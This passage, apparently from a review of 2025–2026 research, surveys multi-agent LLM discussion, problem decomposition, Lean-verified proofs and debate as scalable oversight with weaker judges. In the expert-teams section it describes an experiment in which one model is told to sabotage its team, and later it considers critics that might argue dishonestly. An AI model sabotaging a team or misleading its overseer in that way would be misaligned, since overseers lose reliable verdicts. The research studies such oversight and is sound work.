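The model assumes that copies count answers without weighing the reasons for them, which rules out the main way discussion could help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat a majority vote under other assumptions. Choi and colleagues also tried a version in which any copy that reached the right answer had to keep it, and Qwen's average rose to about 83%. This version has no practical use because it needs an answer key, but it shows that copies often abandon right answers during ordinary discussions.

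A fair test should also give both methods the same number of answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) did this with 23 open-weight models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. Three copies of a model discussed each question over three rounds, producing nine answers, so the paper compared discussion with a vote over nine independent answers. Discussion averaged 84.4% and the vote 84.8%, compared with 80.4% for a single answer. Discussion also used 3.4 times as much text as the vote, because every copy had to read what the others wrote. At first, some transcripts were too long for the models to read in full, which made discussion look 1.8 points worse than the vote. Earlier experiments may have had the same problem without anyone noticing.

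### Revising alone

Fortuna and Bertalanič found much larger gains when their models revised their answers. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of teams of five copies rose from 34.1% to 61.9% after two rounds of revision. But the gain was almost the same with one peer (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points), which would be surprising if the peers' arguments caused it. The prompts asked for the answer first, so most of the models could not reason before answering until they revised. The two models that had reasoned from the start gained much less than most of the others. Fortuna and Bertalanič acknowledge that they did not test models revising without peers.

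In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten copies of a model revise their answers after rereading their own work or after reading the other copies' work. They tested three small models on two sets of questions. Revising alone scored higher in all six cases, though the differences for one model could be due to chance. On mathematics problems with large numbers, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 25.6% to 58.8% with peers, 61.0% alone, and 63.2% after reading reasoning about unrelated problems. Ministral 3 8B started at 24.7% and rose to 48.3% alone but fell to 20.7% with peers.

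On questions from academic subjects, Qwen copies that read their peers' work corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna count this as a net benefit to the individual copies. But more than half the answers were right initially, so about 8% of all answers changed in each direction. This balance is close to what Choi and colleagues' model predicts.

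### Discussion among different models

Copies of the same model may gain little from discussion with each other, so Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each with a vote over nine answers from the same three models. Discussion scored one percentage point lower than voting on average. It did correct mistakes, overturning 64% of wrong initial majorities in mixed teams and 43% in teams of copies. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first exchange.

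Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, report a better result for discussion. They had small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchange short messages in a chat room until they agreed. When the models estimated the number of discs in a jar from a photograph, the average of their opening estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, while the figure they agreed on was off by a factor of about 2.5. Discussion also improved their ratings of research papers and their forecasts for the 2026 football World Cup. Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussing the discs or the papers, so extra time to think does not explain the benefit.

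Unlike the models in the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, these models gave numerical answers. An average weights every estimate equally, so a discussion can beat it just by moving the group towards a more accurate member. In all three tasks, though, the best model's own answers were more accurate than the trio's consensus. Google's model was best at discs and football but worst at judging papers. Discussion may therefore help when a developer doesn't know which model to trust, but a developer who does know would do better to use that model alone.

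The trios' pooled football forecasts were also about as accurate as a strong forecaster outside the group, the betting market Polymarket, even though the models had no recent news. This is encouraging, but it rests on only 44 results, and the trios had to match the market's forecasts rather than find errors in them.

### Teams with one expert

If one member knows much more than the others, the group should mostly follow that member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether models do this. Teams of four discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. Three of the tasks came from psychology: the moon-survival ranking, a similar ranking for survivors of a yacht fire, and a hidden-profile problem about a student election. The teams consisted of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are weak by current standards. The researchers made one member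 an expert by giving it information the others lacked, such as the official reasons for ranking each survival item.

The researchers divided a team's shortfall relative to its expert into two parts. The identification gap is how much the team improves when it learns who the expert is. The leveraging gap is how far the team, even then, falls short of the expert alone. The table shows ranking errors, measured as the total number of places items were out of position.

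| Task | Expert alone | Team that knows who the expert is | Team that does not know | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.4 | 25.1 | 16.2 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 30.6 | 31.8 | 19.1 |
| Student election | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 1.8 |

In the survival tasks, telling teams which member was the expert made little difference, so nearly all of the shortfall was a leveraging gap, meaning a failure to use the expert's knowledge. In the election task, naming the expert removed about two-fifths of the shortfall. Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert, so discussion itself was not the problem.

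The teams had clear instructions to start from the expert's ranking and change it only for a specific reason. An automated search for better wording produced a prompt which stated that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly. This prompt reduced the teams' error on the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, but the expert working alone had an error of 13.6.

Transcripts suggest that the models compromised too readily. In one, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because spacesuits already control temperature. Another member called this a valid point but then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more had larger shortfalls on the moon and election tasks, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.69, but the relationship was not statistically significant on the yacht fire task. Compromise is a plausible cause of the errors,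 since averaging pulls one accurate ranking towards three worse ones, though the correlations do not prove it. The shortfall also grew as teams went from two members to four and eight, presumably because the expert's view was a smaller share of those being combined.

Compromise may also protect a team from sabotage. In another experiment, one member was given the worst possible ranking and told to make the team do badly, while the others had no special information. The team's ranking got only slightly worse. Pappu and colleagues suggest that the others diluted the saboteur's view just as they had diluted the expert's. The experiment had only three runs per condition. The saboteur was also no more capable than its teammates, and a stronger model arguing for a subtle error would be a harder test.

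Pappu and colleagues say that human groups perform as well as their expert once they know who the expert is. The researchers did not test people themselves, and one of the experiments they cite used Mastermind, where it is easier to show that an answer is correct than in a survival ranking. Models seem to defer less than people to a known expert, but nobody has yet shown this with people and models doing the same task.

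### What the gap of 41% measures

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. They report that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of the score they would have reached by choosing a correct member's answer whenever there was one. The table gives other comparisons.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team after discussion | Best single model | Team that knows the best member for each question | Ideal |
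|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 73% | 76% | 78% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 14% | 28% | 29% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 75% | 79.0% |

The 41.1% gap on Humanity's Last Exam is the difference between 28% and 47.5%, as a share of 47.5%. But the team's best member, GPT-5, scored only 29% alone. The team fell short of its best single model by 14% on MATH-500 and by less than 4% on each of the other four benchmarks, which is small enough to be chance.

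On Humanity's Last Exam, a team that included GPT-5 also scored much higher with discussion than with voting. GPT-5 was about twice as accurate as each of its teammates, but they could outvote it. Discussion doubled the team's score, to almost GPT-5's own level, even though the team wasn't told which member was strongest. Pappu and colleagues didn't test how much models improved by revising their answers alone, so some of the gain may come from models reconsidering their answers rather than being persuaded by others.

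When the prompt named the best member for each question, teams scored 36% and outperformed GPT-5. But the researchers used the correct answers to choose that member, so a real team would not have this information. For SimpleQA, the prompt even stated that the chosen member's answer was known to be correct.

Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is using expertise rather than identifying it. That conclusion fits the survival tasks better than the benchmarks. On SimpleQA, identifying the best member raised the team's score by nine points, leaving it about two points short of the ideal. The identification gap was also larger than the remaining gap on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500.

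### Facts that only one member has

Discussion should help most when each member has a different part of the evidence, because voting can't combine facts that the voters haven't shared. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 hidden-profile problems to test this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate, and each has one fact that the others need. Across 15 models, 30.1% of members chose correctly after discussion, compared with 80.7% of models that had all the facts from the start.

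Li and colleagues also gave three of the problems to people, in 24 groups of four.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The pattern was the same for people and GPT-4.1, but discussion closed about half of the gap for people and less than a third for GPT-4.1. Some other models did better. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro models reached 67% after discussion across the 65 problems, and their members sometimes wrote that a fact was new to them and asked for more.

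The models could use the facts but had difficulty sharing them. On 18 of the problems, 3.7% of GPT-4.1 members chose correctly after an ordinary discussion. When the researchers added everything each member knew to its first message, this rose to 92.6%. The prompts may have made sharing harder by limiting each message to one or two sentences and leaving out the fact that members had different information.

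A simple procedure achieved most of this gain without full disclosure. For two rounds, each member stated one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 reached 80% accuracy, and two Gemini models that had been below 20% reached more than 70%. General instructions to disagree were less reliable. Telling one member to dissent roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three problems that people had also attempted, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

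Developers can use such procedures when overseers have read different documents or logs. If one model can read all the facts, developers can instead give them to that model and skip the discussion. Both approaches are harder when a model learned the missing fact in training, because no one can list everything a model has learned, and the model may not identify the fact as relevant until another member asks.

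## Experiments that split one hard problem among limited workers

In the discussion experiments, every member knew what problem the group was trying to solve. Amplification answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. This is more demanding for the workers, who may see only one small part of the problem. In 2018, the research organisation Ought began testing whether people can solve problems this way, an idea it calls factored cognition.

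### People working in relay

In the relay experiment, programmers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematics and programming. One puzzle was to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each person worked for ten minutes, then left their code and notes for someone who had never seen the problem. The organisers estimated that a person working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes.

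Ought counted 281 attempts on 40 problems, totaling about 47 hours of work, and the players solved four problems. That is almost 12 hours per solution, but much of the time went into problems that nobody solved. The average problem got about 70 minutes of work, and 15 got fewer than five attempts, so many chains stopped before one person working alone would have finished. The experiment had no comparison group of people working alone, and some players could not have solved these puzzles under any conditions. The relay was probably less efficient than working alone, but the experiment can't show by how much.

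On one problem, a chain of 41 people worked for a total of nearly seven hours without success, probably because of a single faulty line of code. Each newcomer had ten minutes to understand a long program and find the fault. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes and spending the whole turn reading them. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Amplification needs subtasks like this one, which a programmer can do without knowing what the puzzle is.

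Ought also had people split reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, into trees of smaller questions. Groups of seven to ten met online for an hour at a time, and workers usually had 90 seconds for each part. Ought estimated that a question taking one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up, or about 12 times as long. The groups finished only a few questions, but Ought thought they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time.

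Slowness alone would not rule out amplification, because models work quickly and the main model later learns to give the answers without splitting the problem. But the answers must be right, and these sessions produced too few to measure how often they were.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2019 the organisation switched from having people produce answers to having them evaluate experts' answers. In one design, a judge who could read only 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was being honest about a long music review. The judge could ask the experts a question, but they would again give competing answers, and a new judge had to choose between them. The experts could not lie about quotations from the review, so every dispute could eventually be reduced to what the text said.

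A later test, reported in January 2020, used short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some false claims by spotting implausible steps. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for arguments of one to five steps.

A calculation shows why disagreement is so damaging. Suppose people judge each step correctly 80% of the time, and an argument passes only if every step does. A sound argument of five steps passes 33% of the time, and one with a single bad step passes 8% of the time. Sound arguments pass more often, but the method still rejects two-thirds of them. Asking several people about each step would not help much if the step was ambiguous without the rest of the argument.

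The organisers limited participants' time and what they could see, but most participants were not weak reasoners. The experiments therefore mainly measured what a group loses by splitting a problem. They did not test whether splitting a problem lets a group solve it when no member could solve it alone.

### A million steps without an error

Chains can be much longer with models than with volunteers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi, the disc-moving puzzle that two of Shaw's five groups solved in 1932. With *D* discs, the shortest solution has 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 discs need 1,048,575. Earlier research found that leading reasoning models could usually write out full solutions for five or six discs but almost always failed with more. Meyerson and colleagues got a perfect 20-disc solution from GPT-4.1 mini, a small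 and cheap model.

They did this by asking for one move at a time. Each agent was a fresh copy of the model that saw the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. It chose a move and wrote out the resulting position, which the system passed to the next agent. The strategy had two rules:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disc, move that disc one peg clockwise.
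- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is.

The system discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words) and asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. These long answers were too rare to affect the overall error rate much. Discarding suspicious answers helped mainly by removing many of the cases in which two copies got the same step wrong.

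For each step, the system collected answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, the votes are independent, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with the right one. If the right answer wins, it has received *k* more votes than the wrong one. Swapping all the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and that sequence is less likely by a factor of ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ. Therefore

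P(right answer wins) = *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

When *p* is 99%, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99ᵏ to 1. The chance of a perfect run is the probability corresponding to these odds, raised to the power of 1,048,575.

| Lead required, *k* | Chance of a wrong decision at each step | Average number of wrong decisions per run | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
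| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four adds about one vote per step and makes a run that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. In the actual run, the model was wrong only about once in a thousand steps, so a lead of three was enough.

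The copies have to vote after every step. A copy that is 99% accurate on each move gets 100 moves in a row right only 37% of the time, and two copies that go wrong will rarely do so in the same way. If the copies voted only after 100 moves, the system would need many more samples to find a sequence that clearly led the others, and the number needed grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

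The copies' errors were not fully independent. One step took 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt listed the discs on each peg from bottom to top, and some copies misread the first disc in a list as the top one, which made an illegal move look legal. The right answer was still the most common one at that step. If the wrong answer had been the most common, extra votes would have confirmed it, and that one mistake would have made the whole run fail.

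Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the decomposition, which was one disc move per step, and the strategy, which was the two rules they put in every prompt. They acknowledge that a short computer program could follow the same rules. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan reliably, separately from whether models can think of one.

In a smaller experiment on multiplying five-digit and six-digit numbers, agents proposed ways to split the problem, and other agents voted on the proposals. With enough votes, accuracy reached 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit ones. But there are well-known ways to split multiplication, so this is weak evidence about whether agents could split problems that nobody yet knows how to divide.

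In the million-step run, weaker workers did complete a task that stronger models had failed, but the stronger models had to write out the whole solution in one go. They would presumably have succeeded too if they had been organised in the same way. Meyerson and colleagues chose the small model mainly because it was cheaper.

### When no worker knows the answer to a part

Every agent in the Tower of Hanoi run had all the information it needed. If a part requires a fact that none of the workers knows, splitting the question only shows which fact is missing. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, using 1,433 factual questions from six collections. One question was which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. They split it into which countries were the founders, what their capitals are, and which capital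 is furthest north. They checked every split by hand, so a wrong answer could not be due to a bad split.

Nine models answered each question directly, then with all the parts listed in one prompt, and then one part at a time without seeing the original question. None could look anything up. The table compares Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the six smaller models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three frontier models. The middle column uses whichever way of splitting worked better for Llama.

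| Collection | Llama, directly | Llama, with the question split | Gemini Flash, directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 45.5% | 72.3% | 83.7% |
| Mintaka | 61.6% | 74.3% | 83.2% |
| CRAG | 41.7% | 52.1% | 64.4% |
| HotpotQA | 41.3% | 45.9% | 59.7% |
| FRAMES | 26.6% | 40.6% | 61.4% |
| MuSiQue | 24.5% | 34.1% | 37.2% |

Llama's large gains suggest that it often had the facts it needed but failed to combine them. Yet on all six collections, it scored lower with a correct plan than Gemini Flash did without one. The frontier models gained little from the plans, and answering one part at a time often lowered their scores, as when GPT-5.1 fell from 53.9% to 46.1% on MuSiQue. An error in an early part changes all the later questions, and a worker that can't see the original question is less likely to detect the error.

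Splitting was more useful for finding errors. When a frontier model's direct answer differed from the one it reached by splitting the problem, the direct answer was often wrong. Madhwal and colleagues had models say "I don't know" in these cases, which caught errors better than standard measures of uncertainty. Overseers could use this check without knowing the right answers, but it would miss any false belief that led to the same answer both ways.

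Workers can sometimes hand part of a problem to ordinary software. Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, tested nine models on requests to edit a three-dimensional scene. At first, each model had to work out which object the user meant, which operation to apply and what values to use. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, scored 27%, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 89%. When a program identified the objects and operations wherever the request was unambiguous, these two models scored 85% and 90%.

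The small model caught up because the program did most of the difficult work. The program could not name unlabelled shapes, so that task still depended on the model, and the smallest model scored 67% while the best scored 100%. The test had only 88 items, nine of them about naming shapes, but it shows that nearly equal final scores can be a poor measure of the models' own abilities.

### Parallel and sequential work

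Splitting a problem also adds work, because workers have to pass information to one another. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether splitting was worth this extra work. They compared single agents with four types of team on six kinds of task, using nine models and 260 combinations in all. Teams and single agents were allowed the same total number of working steps, so each team member had fewer. The table shows average success rates on four of the tasks.

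| Task | One agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | About 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | About 21% |
| Common office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | About 56% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Financial analysis suited teams because agents could search news, company filings and other sources at the same time. In Minecraft, each action depended on the one before it. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Only the crafting needed its own agent, since looking up a recipe takes one action and every agent could see the inventory.

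Kim and colleagues conclude that teams tend to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeds more than 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because a single agent succeeded at 62.9% of office work tasks and the best type of team still did slightly better. Their statistical model explains 37% of the variation in performance.

They also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work. These figures estimate the extra work caused by failures of coordination. The share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents. The system also joined the separate workers' answers together without comparing them.

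Teams can save time only on the parts of a task that members can do simultaneously. Computer scientists describe the limit with Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel, then *s* workers can be faster than one by a factor of at most

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

By Amdahl's law, five workers can be up to 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work is parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast if 20% is. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this with teams of one to five agents on programming projects of 20 parts each. The researchers assigned the parts, so the agents did not have to divide the work themselves. Teams worked faster when most parts were independent, though usually by less than the law's maximum. When 16 of the 20 parts depended on one another, adding agents saved almost no time.

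The Tower of Hanoi run was almost entirely sequential too. Splitting it could not save much time, but it made the work more accurate, because each agent needed only a short description of the current position and the system checked each step by a vote. The relay programmers also worked one after another, but they had to pass on a half-finished program and their reasons for writing it that way. Whether a sequential task can be split therefore depends largely on how much each worker has to know about the earlier work.

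### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to divide. Once a theorem is stated precisely, one worker can prove it while others use it without reading the proof. A program called Lean can check each proof if someone writes it in Lean's language. Lean proofs need far more detail than proofs written for people, who can fill in obvious steps themselves.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

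Dividing the work was not enough. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), agents in early attempts forgot which results depended on which and repeated one another's work. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to the Prove2Me platform, which keeps a shared map of the theorems and the links between them. Agents used the map to choose what to prove next, so they did not have to remember the whole project.

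Agents also checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes agents correcting one another. In one case, an agent found that a lemma (an intermediate result) another agent expected to take days relied on a theorem the team expected to take months. Missing such a mistake would have wasted time, but it could not have made the final proof wrong, because Lean accepts a theorem only when every result it relies on has a proof.

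The main danger of a conjunctive task is that one unnoticed error among thousands of parts can spoil the whole. Lean removes this danger by checking every part against the same fixed rules, and two independent checking programs confirmed the result.

Axiom Math, an AI company, completed an even larger proof in October 2026. It classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which are mathematical structures that describe symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which filled about 15,000 pages. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which started from a plan of the proof and wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project also found a problem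 in a published argument and used a different route around it.

Han (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that a separate project at Tsinghua University has proved part of the same classification, using a network of 30,298 mathematical statements. The longest chain in which each statement depends on the previous one has 458 levels, which limits how much of the work can run in parallel. If every statement took equally long, unlimited workers could finish at most about 66 times as fast as one. In practice, running independent tasks at the same time made the work 4.2 times as fast.

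These projects show how far capable agents can divide a task when its parts are stated exactly and a program can check every step, but none shows weak reasoners matching a strong one. Anthropic used an internal model about as capable as Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest of 2026, and both Anthropic and Axiom followed proofs that mathematicians had already found. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem thinks we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result.

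They also show how little a person may have to check. Someone who trusts Lean can accept the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without reading any of its 13 million lines, as long as the one-line statement at the top means what it should. The classification of finite simple groups requires more checking, because its statement refers to several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. Lean can confirm that the proof is valid given the definitions of these groups, but a mathematician still has to judge whether the definitions are right.

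## Experiments in which weaker judges, alone or in panels, decide a debate

Few questions have a checker as reliable as Lean. Irving and colleagues designed debate for questions that lack one. To measure how well debate works, researchers still use questions with known answers, but they don't show the answers to the judge.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Early experiments made judges weaker by not letting them read all of a long passage before they answered hard multiple-choice questions about it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew the passage write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges were no more accurate with the arguments than without them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*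 (2022), Parrish's team added a round of counterarguments, and the debates still made no difference to accuracy.

Later experiments had better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited members of a university debate team, who could show the judge quotations from a story the judge could not read. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single expert defended a wrong answer half the time. Compared with AI debaters, the skilled human debaters made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy, probably because nobody corrects a skilled consultant who defends a wrong answer.

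Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges answer similar questions. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

These experiments show that debaters can pick out evidence for someone who doesn't have it. An overseer of a more capable model may instead have all the evidence but be unable to understand it.

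### When the judge has the same information

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations on nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro models debated, and four models of different strength judged. When only the debaters could read an article, debate helped every judge except the weakest. But judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

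The table shows what happened on questions in mathematics, logic, science and other subjects where the debaters had no extra information.

| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly higher |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions, but consultancy is a weak baseline. If a judge always trusts the consultant, the judge will be right only half the time, even on questions the judge could have answered alone.

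Kenton and colleagues also tried a fairer version, in which the strong model chose which answer to defend. It chose correctly 84% of the time on the questions without a hidden article, so a judge who always agreed with it would be right just as often without catching any errors. When a second model argued against it, judges caught its wrong answers much more often but also rejected more of its right ones. Whether the second model was worth having therefore depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

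### A critic that judges better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions that predict when a critic will help. A strong model proposed a solution, and another copy of that model, acting as critic, argued that the solution was right or wrong. A weaker model then judged the solution. In the consultancy baseline, the strong model defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids.

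Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right solutions and wrong ones. If three-quarters of the solutions are right, a judge who accepts every solution has 75% accuracy but a macro-F1 of about 43%. The table shows how many points debate added to the judge's macro-F1, and how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for themselves.

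| Debater (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
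| Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |

The first three pairings worked on programming and the last two on logic. The gains of 1.4 and −0.2 points could easily be due to chance. The first pairing's gain is a range because it fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt.

In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected right ones about as often as before. A critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program failed.

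Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved. Neither held in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic.

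This explanation is plausible, but it rests on five pairings. A characteristic unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two. The researchers had also considered other explanations, such as how much better each model was at checking solutions than at producing them. Because the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment can't show whether both are necessary.

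In the successful pairings, the judge's score after hearing the critic was within three points of the critic's own, so the debate brought the judge to about the critic's level but not clearly above it. A developer who trusted the critic could use its verdicts directly, without the judge. The judge is useful mainly when the critic might be dishonest, which this experiment did not test. The critic was free to agree with the solution, and the researchers accepted in an online discussion, *When does debate help a weak judge*, that their form of debate is not adversarial.

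Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94 to 99% of the time. A single critique takes less computation than a debate, so developers who only need a verdict on visible work may not need the later rounds. Irving and colleagues wanted those rounds for arguments too long for a judge to read, but these solutions were short enough to read.

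In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a weaker model questioned a single stronger one. The answers that the weaker model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### People as judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges do better than one. They recruited 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

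The table shows how often judges chose the true statement. The last two rows give the accuracy of individuals, who answered again after discussing the debate.

| Procedure | At the start | After the debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Majority vote, debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
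| Discussion among people, debate | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models, debate | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The improvements for single judges in debate and for both kinds of vote were statistically significant, but the low starting figures exaggerate them. Judges who ignored the debate and flipped a coin would also have improved on 41.3%, since they would have been right half the time. With so few single judges, their final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than a coin flip.

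Voting itself added little. Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people from the single-judge and discussion conditions instead of recruiting separate panels to vote. After the debate, those people were individually right about 61% of the time. A majority vote added one or two points to that, and a weighted vote added about four. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of three people would have been right about 66% of the time. The gain of 19 points looks so large partly because the voters started slightly below 50% and ended above it. Condorcet's theorem implies that voting lowers accuracy in the first case and raises it in the second.

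Weighting votes by confidence makes sense here because confident judges were more accurate. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. A developer could accept those verdicts and look for other evidence on the rest. Consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side, made people more confident but not more accurate, so confidence would be a poor guide there.

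Groups of two to four people had three to ten minutes to discuss the debate afterwards, but this did not improve their accuracy, which stayed at about 62 or 63%. They had all read the same debate, so they may have had few new facts or arguments to offer one another.

### Panels of model judges

Model judges were harder to test because most were already accurate without debate. Before reading any debate, five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chose the true statement 85% to 93% of the time. Debate significantly improved the accuracy of only one of them, GPT-5.2, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

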